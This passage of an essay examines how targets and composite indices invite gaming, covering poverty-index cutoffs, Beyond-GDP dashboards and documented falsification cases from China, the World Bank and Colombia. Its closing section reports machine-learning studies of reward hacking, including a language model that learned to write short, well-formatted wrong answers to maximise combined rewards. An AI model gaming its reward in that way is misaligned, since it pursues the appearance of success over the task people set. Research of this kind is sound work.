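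In the Human Development Index, income above $75,000 a head adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, were over that limit in 2023, so their governments could raise their scores further only through health or education. The 2010 version had no such cap and set the maximum at the highest income on record, the $108,211 that the United Arab Emirates reached in 1980.

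### Two cutoffs and a jump

The global multidimensional poverty index is built from household data instead of national averages. It uses a method that Alkire developed with the economist James Foster, which has two kinds of cutoff. The first kind applies to each of ten indicators separately. For instance, a household is deprived in school attendance if any school-age child is out of school, and in drinking water if the nearest safe source is at least a 30-minute round trip away.

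The second cutoff applies to the weighted total. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance have a weight of 1/6 each. Electricity, sanitation, water, housing, cooking fuel and assets have a weight of 1/18 each. Statisticians add up the weights of a household's deprivations and classify everyone in it as poor if the total is at least 1/3. The index, which Alkire and Foster call M0, is

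M0 = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is their average deprivation score.

Suppose that four people out of ten are poor, with deprivation scores of 6/18, 9/18, 9/18 and 18/18. The share of people who are poor (H) is 0.4, their average score (A) is 0.583, and the index (M0), which is the product of the two, is 0.233. A government has the money to remove one deprivation of weight 1/18, such as a lack of electricity. If it helps the most deprived person, his score falls to 17/18 and M0 falls by 0.0056. If it helps the least deprived poor person, her score falls to 5/18, which is below the poverty cutoff, so the index no longer counts any of her remaining deprivations. M0 then falls by 0.033, six times as much.

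A government could even lower M0 by making a poorer person worse off. Taking the electricity supply from someone with a score of 9/18 and giving it to the person with 6/18 would lower M0 by 0.028. The government also has little reason to start with the most deprived person, because bringing him below the cutoff would take 13 improvements of this size. Together they would lower M0 by 0.1, an average of about 0.0077 each.

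The jump comes from the second cutoff, so other ways of adding up the same scores would give different rewards.

| Measure | Fall if the least deprived poor person gains | Fall if the most deprived person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are poor (H) | 0.1 | 0 |
| M0, cutoff at one third | 0.033 | 0.0056 |
| Average score, no cutoff | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Average squared score, no cutoff | 0.0034 | 0.0108 |

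M0 is clearly better than the simple headcount that Sen criticised. But dropping the second cutoff would remove the distortion, and squaring the scores would reverse it. The drawback is that the measure would no longer identify a group of people as poor, since anyone with a single deprivation would add to it. That may be too serious a drawback for a statistic meant to count the poor, but it seems acceptable for a target.

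News reports mostly give the headcount, which makes the incentive worse. Down To Earth's account of the 2026 report opens its poverty section with the number of poor people, an estimated 1.2 billion in 108 countries, and the first rise since the index began in 2010.

UNDP's worked example, with four imaginary households, shows what the cutoff would mean in practice. One household has five members and a score of 7/18, and another has seven members and a score of 13/18. Neither has electricity or safe water nearby. If the government can supply both services to only one of them, choosing the smaller, less deprived household lowers the index by 0.097, compared with 0.039 for the larger, more deprived one.

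A third household in the example has lost a child within the past five years and cooks with solid fuel. Its score is 4/18, so it adds nothing to the index. If it lost its electricity, the index would not change. In principle, the government could take services from every household with a score below 5/18 without changing the index, as long as no household's score rose above 5/18.

### What the poverty index treats as exchangeable

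The cutoffs for single indicators work like floors in one respect. A water supply better than the standard does not improve a family's score, so better supplies for some families cannot offset inadequate water for others. Below the standards, however, deprivations trade off against one another at fixed rates. For a household whose deprivation score is far above the one-third cutoff, ending a child's undernourishment counts the same as providing electricity, a private toilet and a clean stove together. Nussbaum would reject this trade-off because she treats each capability as a separate entitlement. She would also reject classifying a household as not poor when its only deprivation is an undernourished child.

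The fixed rates also encourage superficial ways of reducing measured poverty. A household counts as deprived in assets if it has no car or truck and owns at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator. A carless family whose only listed item is a telephone, and whose total score is exactly 6/18, would stop counting as poor if it were given a radio. The child mortality indicator can improve without any policy, because in surveys that record dates, a death stops counting after five years.

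These faults matter less when the index is used only to describe poverty. Unlike the HDI, it can show whether the same families lack both schooling and water, because all the data on a household come from the same survey. UNDP can also split the total by indicator. In its four-household example, health accounts for 29.6 per cent of poverty, education for 33.3 per cent and living standards for 37.1 per cent.

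Reading H and A separately partly reveals the strategy of helping the least deprived. In the example with ten people, when the least deprived poor person leaves poverty, H falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but A rises from 0.583 to 0.667 because those still poor are worse off on average. UNDP also counts people with scores of at least 1/2, whom it calls severely poor, and reports how widely scores vary among the poor. An auditor could use these figures to check how a ministry had reduced the total. But if household scores also decide who gets benefits, families and local officials have a reason to misreport them, and these checks would not detect that.

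### Thirty-one indicators and no total

The best-known earlier attempt to replace GDP came in 2009 from the commission led by Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi. It urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being, and to consider well-being together with sustainability. It left others to construct indexes.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which also included Stiglitz, went further in 2026 by naming the indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover current well-being, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover sustainability, measured through stocks such as natural and human capital. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for 2030 that UN members have agreed, so many countries have the data.

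The group favours a dashboard mainly because separate figures show where a country is strong or weak, which helps officials decide what to do. It also warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growing economic or human capital hides ecological damage because a single total lets one offset the other. This argument against letting one good compensate for another is close to Nussbaum's. The group declines to reduce some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, to numbers. It wants legal commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutions to guard against them.

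The group concedes that a dashboard cannot clearly show whether a country is better off overall or how far it has progressed. It even says that GDP is easy to communicate and compare because it is narrow.

A government that wanted only to do well on this dashboard would first have to choose a measure of success, most likely the number of indicators that had improved. That count is a composite index with weights that nobody chose. Material conditions and work have three indicators under current well-being, while life satisfaction has one. A cash transfer to poor families could improve up to four of the 31 indicators: household income, the Gini index of income inequality, the poverty rate and perhaps the multidimensional poverty index. A mental health programme that did as much good might improve only two, life satisfaction and loneliness.

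Some indicators would also reward means instead of ends. One of the equity indicators is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, although the group says it left out enabling conditions, such as research and state capacity, to stick to outcomes. A government could build the roads and report progress while the clinics they lead to stayed shut. Other indicators are harder to exploit than those in the HDI. The dashboard counts the children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, so a government could not improve its result just by filling classrooms, though it might by drilling children for the tests.

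All of these figures are less useful for holding ministers to account when they are published late. Several indicators appear two to four years late, by which time the minister responsible may have left the post. The group wants figures at least once a year and notes that GDP is influential partly because it comes out every quarter.

### Where the weights come from

Anyone who wants a total as well as a dashboard must choose weights, and the group sorts the methods for doing this into two families. One derives the weights from the data, for instance by giving more weight to indicators that tend to rise and fall together. The other sets them on ethical or conceptual grounds. The group objects that methods in the first family still depend on value judgements that nobody states.

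Such an index has a further problem when it becomes a target, because its weights can change with the deprivations it measures. One version gives a deprivation more weight the fewer people suffer from it. Suppose the weight of lacking electricity is the share of people who have it. If 10 per cent lack it, the weight is 0.9 and the contribution to the index is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If 90 per cent lack it, the weight is 0.1 and the contribution is still 0.09. Access to electricity could therefore fall from 90 to 10 per cent of a country's people without changing its score.

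The HDI's equal weights are easy to explain, but the group calls them essentially arbitrary. They are also not equal in any useful sense, because their effect depends on the scale used for each measure. If UNDP still used a plain average and raised the maximum for life expectancy from 85 to 90 years, the value of a year of life would fall from 10.2 to 9.5 per cent of income, even though each weight would still be one third. Under the geometric mean it now uses, the maximums do not affect the trade-off, but the minimums do, as Zimbabwe's 51 cents showed.

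The remaining methods take the weights from people. Experts or the public can deliberate about them, which makes the judgements explicit, but the result then depends on the framing of the questions and on who takes part. Researchers can instead estimate weights from individuals' preferences, with the difficulties that Benjamin and colleagues met. Whichever method produces the weights, a government could exploit them once it knew them. The methods differ more in how easily outsiders can see the weights and argue about them. This is easier with a published list of equal weights than with a statistical procedure, and it would be easier still with a published table of trade-offs, of the kind Ravallion had to work out for himself.

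### Two headline measures and no agreement

The group recommended that a few headline measures accompany the dashboard, but after long deliberation its members could not agree on any. Their report describes two options.

The first is household disposable income per head, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment raises the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowers it for less equal ones. The group gives no formula, but a simple version would multiply income by (1 − G)/(1 − G*), where G is the country's Gini index and G* is the reference. With a reference of 0.35, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.45 would score about $16,900. A country with an income of $18,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would score higher, at about $19,400. In the first country, lowering the Gini by 0.01 would raise the score as much as increasing income by 1.8 per cent.

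The main attraction of this option is that most countries already have the data. As a target, it would reward only growth and redistribution. The choice of inequality measure would also matter. For example, if the measure were the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent, a government could improve it by moving money from that group to people just below it, without helping anyone poor.

The second option takes the first option's score and reduces it further wherever health, environmental quality or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark, such as the median country's level. It is related to equivalent income, and Fleurbaey, who advised the group, co-wrote the paper it is based on. The main obstacle is finding weights that reflect people's preferences. Researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not for several of the other dimensions.

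A measure that only imposes penalties gives countries no incentive to improve beyond the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark for life expectancy is 73 years and each year below it deducts about 5 per cent of income. A country at 68 years with an income of $10,000 would score about $7,800 and would have a strong reason to improve its hospitals. A country at 78 years would gain nothing from a further year, and could let life expectancy fall by five years without lowering its score. The benchmark would therefore work as a soft floor for health. This might be acceptable in a measure meant to direct attention to the worst shortfalls, but the designers would need to set the benchmark high enough that few countries could let life expectancy fall without a penalty.

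Governments are now divided much as the experts are. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions for a paper on the main elements of a future agreement, and sent the paper to member states on 4 September. Some contributors want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. By 10 November the process had resumed under Spain and Malaysia, with thematic discussions planned before negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

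The consequences the resolution attaches to the indicators may matter as much as whether it includes a total. The expert group wants governments to use the dashboard in budgeting and accountability, and international bodies to use well-being measures in financing decisions and in classifying countries. The September paper also suggests that such measures could in time inform development finance. The dashboard would then become a target, and poorer countries might gain or lose money depending on their results.

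Under the current plans, each government would also adapt the indicators to its own priorities, and its statistical office would do the technical work. The United Nations reports that Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and that the UK tracks 59 of its own. Local knowledge is a good reason for this freedom, but the freedom also lets a government choose the standards it will be judged by. The expert group seems aware of this danger in at least one case, since it allows countries to replace the international poverty line with a national one but adds in a footnote that the national line should not be lower.

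## What happened when institutions were judged by one number or by many

Many officials' promotions or funding already depend on figures that they largely produce themselves. Poorer governments would be in the same position if the UN's well-being measures came to influence development finance. Some officials are judged by one number, some by a composite index and some by several separate measures. An official who wants a better score can do what the people who set the target wanted, shift money and attention away from things that don't affect the score to things that do, or falsify the data, which changes only the score.

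### Growth targets and local GDP in China

Chinese local officials win promotion partly by meeting targets for growth and investment. Local governments fund the bureaus that measure local growth and decide their staff's promotions, although the bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS). *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the bureaus' figures with the national accounts, which the NBS compiles itself using the same surveys and additional data of its own. After the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP added up to about 5 per cent more than the country's.

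The consumption figures of China's provinces matched the national ones almost exactly, but by 2016 their investment figures exceeded the national ones by about 13 per cent of GDP. An invented yuan of either raises reported GDP by the same amount. However, consumption figures come mainly from household surveys, while investment figures come from local governments' unaudited reports on their own projects, with no penalty for misreporting. Because the accounts have to balance, the statistics bureaus also recorded large inflows of goods and services from elsewhere, for which they had no data.

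Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts to check whether the NBS had corrected the local figures enough. Local governments have to pass at least half of this tax to the central government, so a province that declared imaginary sales would lose money. The receipts suggest that the corrections were about right until 2007–8 and too small afterwards. They estimate that output grew by about 9.7 per cent a year between 2010 and 2016, before adjusting for inflation, compared with an official rate of 11.5 per cent. This estimate assumes that tax receipts stayed proportional to industrial output, which they call their strongest assumption. But a separate model based on night lights, electricity use, rail freight and similar indicators also suggests that the corrections became too small.

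This is a clear case of falsification, but the lack of audits may not be why investment in particular was inflated, because officials also had targets for investment itself. In 2014 a vice director of the NBS complained that some regions set unrealistic investment targets and passed them down to lower levels of government.

### Growth figures and night lights

National governments also exaggerate growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the GDP that countries report with the night-time light that satellites record over them. Light increases with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same growth in light, autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies do. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so one whose economy grew by 4 per cent would report about 5.4 per cent.

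Autocracies might also differ from democracies in how much light their economies give off. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), finds that economic structure, statistical capacity and electrification do not explain the gap, which widens in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stops being eligible for foreign aid. Street lighting is unlikely to follow the electoral calendar, so the timing is good evidence that governments exaggerate on purpose.

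In Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, an interview about the research, Martinez says that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption rather than figures that third parties can check, such as international trade. All these components count equally towards GDP, so a government benefits equally from inflating any of them. The difference is therefore fairly good evidence that independent data limit falsification, and it is not complicated by separate investment targets, as the evidence from China is.

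It also supports one argument for keeping measures separate, since these governments raised the total by exaggerating the components that were easiest to fake, as the governor could with his average score. Researchers caught the exaggeration partly because they could examine each component separately.

Democratic governments would like to report high growth too, but the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* says checks and balances make it harder for them to exaggerate. As an extreme example of what statisticians can face without such protection, it notes that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because of the results.

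### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The final edition, in 2019, covered 190 economies and 11 sets of indicators, according to the World Bank. Developing countries cared about their rank because it could affect their ability to attract foreign investment, according to the Press Herald.

The Bank paused the reports in 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and hired a law firm to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, found that a draft of the 2018 edition had China falling from 78th place to 85th. The Bank was then negotiating with its members, including China, for more capital. Aides to its president asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China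 would rise to 70th, but the Bank's leaders rejected the change for political reasons. Another idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but that would have helped competing countries too.

In the end, a few managers looked for data points that someone could reasonably question and that they could change with little damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effects, and no other country had one like it, so no other score would move. China's score rose by less than a point, enough to put it back in 78th place.

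Machen and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from the offices of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. They found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. In a statement quoted by Niepelt in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues do not accuse Chinese officials of improper conduct. The falsification they describe took place inside the Bank, which published the index, rather than in the governments being ranked.

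The 2020 edition had similar problems. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved country, and left out three Azerbaijani reforms. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that, with the correct data, Saudi Arabia would have lost first place and Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the reports measured. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like payment for a better rank.

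The composite index made the Chinese change worthwhile. Without an overall rank, the same three alterations would have slightly improved three separate scores, and there would have been no 78th place to defend. Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 report, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events justified his concern about how easily the rankings could be manipulated. But a powerful member country could also press the Bank about one of the separate scores, and staff who were afraid to refuse an instruction about the total would probably have been afraid to refuse that too.

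The Bank replaced the reports with Business Ready, which gives no overall score. It gives each country three main scores and ten scores by topic, and sorts countries into five equal groups on each score. A country just below the boundary between two groups can still move up with a small change, and the press still reports winners. At the launch, Lawder of Reuters named Hungary, Estonia and Singapore as the leaders in the three main categories.

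At the same time, the Bank began to keep a record of every change and to publish all the detailed data so that outsiders can reproduce the results. It also uses governments' answers only to cross-check those of private experts. If the new scores turn out to be more trustworthy, nobody will be able to tell whether the reason is the lack of a total score or the new safeguards.

### Blue-sky days

Since 2005, Chinese city leaders' evaluations have depended partly on the environment. The main measure of air quality was the number of "blue-sky days", on which an official pollution index stayed at or below 100. According to *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013), between 2006 and 2010 a city got 20 points if at least 85 per cent of its days qualified, none if fewer than 30 per cent did, and a proportional score in between. Each extra blue-sky day in that range therefore added about a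 tenth of a point, while a day that narrowly missed the limit added nothing.

Ghanem and Zhang examined ten years of the cities' self-reported daily readings. Pollution depends on the weather as well as on factories and traffic, so days just above the limit should be about as common as days just below it. For coarse particles (PM10), there were sharply fewer days just above the limit than just below it in 61 cities, or 55 per cent of those tested. Chance alone would produce this in only five or six cities.

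Some cities closed factories for a few days to meet their targets, which does reduce pollution, at least briefly. The closures would put more days below the limit, but no city can control its air precisely enough to produce a sharp break in the readings at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang still describe their result as evidence consistent with manipulation rather than proof. The suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind, when false figures would have been harder to spot.

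The blue-sky rule was in effect a set of floors, because the index took its value from the worst of three pollutants. A city had to keep PM10, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide all within their limits on the same day. The three limits didn't make the count hard to fake, though. Extra floors make gaming harder only if officials would otherwise struggle to meet them, and most cities were already meeting the limits for the two gases. PM10 caused about 74 per cent of the failures, and it was also the easiest reading to manipulate because its daily average needed only 12 hours of valid data, compared with 18 for the gases. A city could therefore discard more of its bad hours and blame faulty equipment.

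Higher stakes seem to have made the problem worse. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* studied 37 large cities and found a similar break at the limit, which grew after 2003, when a national award began requiring at least 80 per cent of days to be blue-sky days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, estimate that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of the blue-sky days it reported each year, or between 10 and 42 days in a year with 250 reported.

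Judging officials on air quality as well as growth does not seem to have made the growth figures more accurate. Chen and colleagues estimate that GDP was overstated by more after 2008, when environmental results already counted. But the global financial crisis hit that same year, and may have given officials a larger shortfall in growth to cover up.

### Automatic monitors and captured monitors

China then kept the air quality targets but changed how it collected the data. New automatic stations sent their readings straight to the central government and the public. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and after automation. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The cities switched on different dates, and it is very unlikely that the air in so many of them became this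 much dirtier just as they switched, so most of the increase must have been pollution that the cities had previously hidden.

According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, so a few bad cities cannot explain the result. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had left them less protected than they wanted to be.

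Even after automation, officials tampered with the stations themselves. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that they would not become too close to local officials.

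The cities found another way to influence the firms, by giving them other contracts. The chance that a city had given a contract to the firm that would later run its stations was 12.5 per cent before the reform, and it rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. There was no such increase in cities whose leaders were 58 or over, and so too close to retirement.

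After a city signed one of these contracts, its stations reported less pollution, but satellites detected no improvement. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities where it happened. Satellite readings are less precise than ground readings, and the cities chose when to sign. But if a firm lowered its readings beforehand in the hope of winning a contract, as it might have, the comparison would understate the effect.

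The contracts also led environmental officials to take less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Officials took more action against the more distant firms, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. Enforcement against noise and water pollution did not change in the same way. Falsifying the readings diverted enforcement because a city that could get good readings without cleaner air had less reason to confront its large polluters.

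The monitors therefore had the same conflict of interest as the World Bank, which sold advice to countries it also ranked. An outside body is a poor check on people who can become its customers. More accurate air data may also have done harm elsewhere, since *E vs G* links the automatic network to earnings manipulation by Chinese companies.

### English hospitals

Between 2001 and 2005, the English health service gave each hospital trust a rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, and on a longer list of other indicators. Managers whose trusts got no stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes two problems under this system: neglect of work that had no target, and falsified data. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments,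 and 25 patients lost their sight as a result. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not enforce its targets in the same way. They found that waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, with no sign that English hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients were leaving hospital in worse health.

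Both accounts could be right. Bevan and Hood show that gaming happened and could do terrible harm, but a collection of cases cannot show how common it was. The comparison with Scotland suggests that gaming did not cancel out the overall gain, but 25 patients going blind would hardly affect a national average. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether several measures are better than one, because it tests the effect of enforcing targets and the English system combined its many indicators into a single rating.

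### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia has used a composite index to decide which families receive benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Local officials interviewed each household about circumstances such as its housing, schooling and possessions. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and families below a cutoff qualified. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it. This gap appeared suddenly in the late 1990s, when local officials received the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

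The score used many items both before and after the officials learnt the formula, and the families had just as much to gain in both periods. The timing suggests that knowing the weights mattered more than the number of items.

This is the best field evidence for the idea that people cannot exploit a formula that doesn't exist, or at least one they haven't seen. But secrecy also keeps families from challenging a score, because they do not know how officials calculated it. It also prevents the public debate about weights that both Sen and the defenders of a single measure want.

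### A bank that left the weights to its managers

All of these systems combined their measures when they gave out rewards. A large financial services firm came closer to keeping them separate. It judged its branch managers with a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and other measures, and supervisors looked at all the measures and used their own judgement to set each manager's bonus. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied which measures influenced the bonuses.

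The supervisors gave most of the weight to financial results. They changed their criteria from one quarter to the next, considered factors that were not on the scorecard, and ignored some measures that predicted future profits. Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they didn't know what the firm was rewarding. The firm eventually went back to a formula, based only on revenue.

The problem was that the people using the scorecard reduced it to a few measures, though nobody had decided that they should. The study does not report that branch managers falsified data or neglected their work. The bank's experience also supports Jensen's claim that people with many objectives are hard to hold to account, although here it was the supervisors who could justify almost any decision. A written minimum standard for customer service, for example, would have made that measure harder for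 them to ignore.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | How measures became a reward | Who produced the data | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese local GDP | Targets for growth and investment | Local bureaus | None for investment | Falsification |
| GDP in autocracies | One total | National governments | Mainly on trade | Falsification |
| Doing Business | One rank from many indicators | The World Bank | No routine audit | Falsification by the publisher |
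| Chinese air before automation | Three limits, one daily pass | City governments | None | Falsification |
| Chinese air after 2016 | Environmental targets | Private firms | Weakened by contracts | Falsification and diversion |
| English hospitals | Many indicators, one star rating | Health service bodies | Some inspections | Real gains, with some of both |
| Colombian benefits | One score from many items | Local interviewers | Weak | Falsification |
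| The bank's scorecard | Supervisors' judgement | The bank | Not the main issue | Neither |

People falsified data under single numbers, composite indices and sets of limits. Falsification was more closely associated with a lack of independent data than with the number of measures. But a Chinese mayor's career and a Colombian family's health insurance were also higher stakes than a branch manager's quarterly bonus, which may be why nobody at the bank seems to have faked anything.

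The cases are also not a fair sample. Economists can detect a cluster of results just below a cutoff without knowing the true figures, so they tend to study systems that have cutoffs. Falsification is also easier to find than diversion, because researchers can use satellite data and tax records to expose a false figure, whereas diversion harms things that often nobody has measured. So the table probably understates how much effort officials diverted.

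Most of the systems with several measures combined them into a single result. The English health service used star ratings, Colombia used a score, and Chinese cities classed each day as a blue-sky day or not. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about composite indices and cutoffs, but very little about the arrangement that Nussbaum's followers would favour, in which each good has its own demanding minimum and someone independent measures all of them.

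### A comparison that would isolate the number of measures

None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of measures. Greenstone and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of who controls the data, Camacho and Conover the effect of knowing the formula, and Propper and colleagues the effect of enforcing targets. The World Bank could have produced a useful comparison by dropping the overall rank a few years before introducing its safeguards, but it had good reasons not to wait.

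A proper test would vary the rule for combining the measures and keep everything else the same. Suppose a government wants to improve vaccination, reading and access to clean water, and it collects the same data from every district and offers each the same prize. By lottery, half the districts win the prize if the average of their three scores reaches a set level, and the other half win only if each score reaches its own level. Paying districts for each point on each score would not test separate measures, because the payments would add up to a weighted sum. The two rules would also have to be about equally hard to meet honestly. Otherwise, districts might cheat more under one rule simply because it was harder.

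A second lottery would decide which districts get independent checks on their data. This would show whether separate floors discourage falsification by themselves or only when somebody verifies the figures. Researchers would then run their own survey, with no reward depending on the results. It would repeat the three official measures to expose false reports. It would also measure some goods that neither rule rewards, such as road safety and mental health, to detect diversion.

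The experiment would need about 500 districts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the two rules. It would need about 2,000 to find out whether independent checks change that difference by a quarter of a standard deviation. Few countries have that many districts, but quite a few have that many schools or clinics.

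## Experiments in machine learning with one reward or several

This comparison is much easier to run in machine learning than in schools or clinics. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to get more reward. Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure step by step by training the program for longer or changing a setting. In a simulated world, they also define the true objective, so they can track how well the program meets it while being trained on a proxy.

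In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied the effect of optimising a proxy reward in small simulated worlds, such as a grid of squares that an agent moves around. They drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That share depends on which worlds and proxies they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

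Their explanation is geometric. The courses of action open to the agent form a shape with flat sides and corners, and hard optimisation pushes the agent to a corner. A proxy close to the true reward leads to the same corner as the true reward would. A proxy further off may start the agent in a good direction but still lead it to the wrong corner. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. But each agent pursued only one proxy, so the experiments don't show whether several would have helped.

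### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that this reward is a scalar. Silver and colleagues say a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and they treat learning with several objectives as a solution for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues dispute this and argue against relying on scalar rewards. Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, makes a broader claim, quoted in the lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022), that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal.

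*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) explains that no single way of behaving will generally maximise several rewards at once, and that the most common workaround is to combine them in a weighted sum. So nearly all the experiments compare ways of combining rewards, and very few compare combining them with keeping them separate.

Some methods keep the rewards separate for longer. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and rates each by how far its total reward lies above the group's average, divided by the spread. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, their ratings are −1 and 1. The ratings are the same if the second answer passes both, so the extra success makes no difference. *GDPO* (2026), a paper from Nvidia, scales each reward separately before adding them, which gives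 −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also credits each reward only to the parts of an answer that it concerns. Both papers report better results than the methods they compare. Keeping rewards separate gives the program clearer feedback, which is a real advantage but is different from making the rewards harder to exploit.

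### Reward models, ensembles and constraints

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often train a second program to predict which answers people would prefer. This second program is called a reward model. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained a reward model on data labelled by a "gold standard" reward and then optimised a language model to score highly on the reward model. The language model's gold-standard score rose and then fell. The decline was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

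An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2024 and, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found that ensembles reduce gaming but do not eliminate it. Some gaming may remain because reward models trained on the same data are likely to overrate some of the same answers.

Another remedy is to treat some rewards as constraints. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among existing approaches, citing Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). A constraint can be a floor, like those for health and education, or a ceiling, which stops a program from collecting more of a reward once it no longer tracks quality. With a ceiling on politeness, for example, the program would get no further reward for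 flattering people beyond that point.

### Accurate rewards, badly combined

Yuan and colleagues show that adding rewards together can do harm even when each reward is accurate. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems with three rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 within five training steps, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have gained about 0.70. The model had learnt to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. Once it did so most of the time, it had few correct answers to learn from, which made recovery difficult.

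Their remedy adjusts the weights during training, giving more to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems for one of the two models they trained.

| Training | Correct answers | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
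| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

By the plain average, the fixed weights did best. Calling the result a failure assumes that correctness matters more than tidiness, which means the weights were wrong from the start. Fixed weights also don't always have this effect. On the other model, which began with 8.5 per cent of its answers correct, fixed weights raised the figure to 15.9 per cent and changing weights raised it to 18.6 per cent. The program with changing weights still optimises a single number at each step, so the experiment supports revising a single measure as circumstances change but doesn't test giving it up.

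### Changing only how the criteria combine

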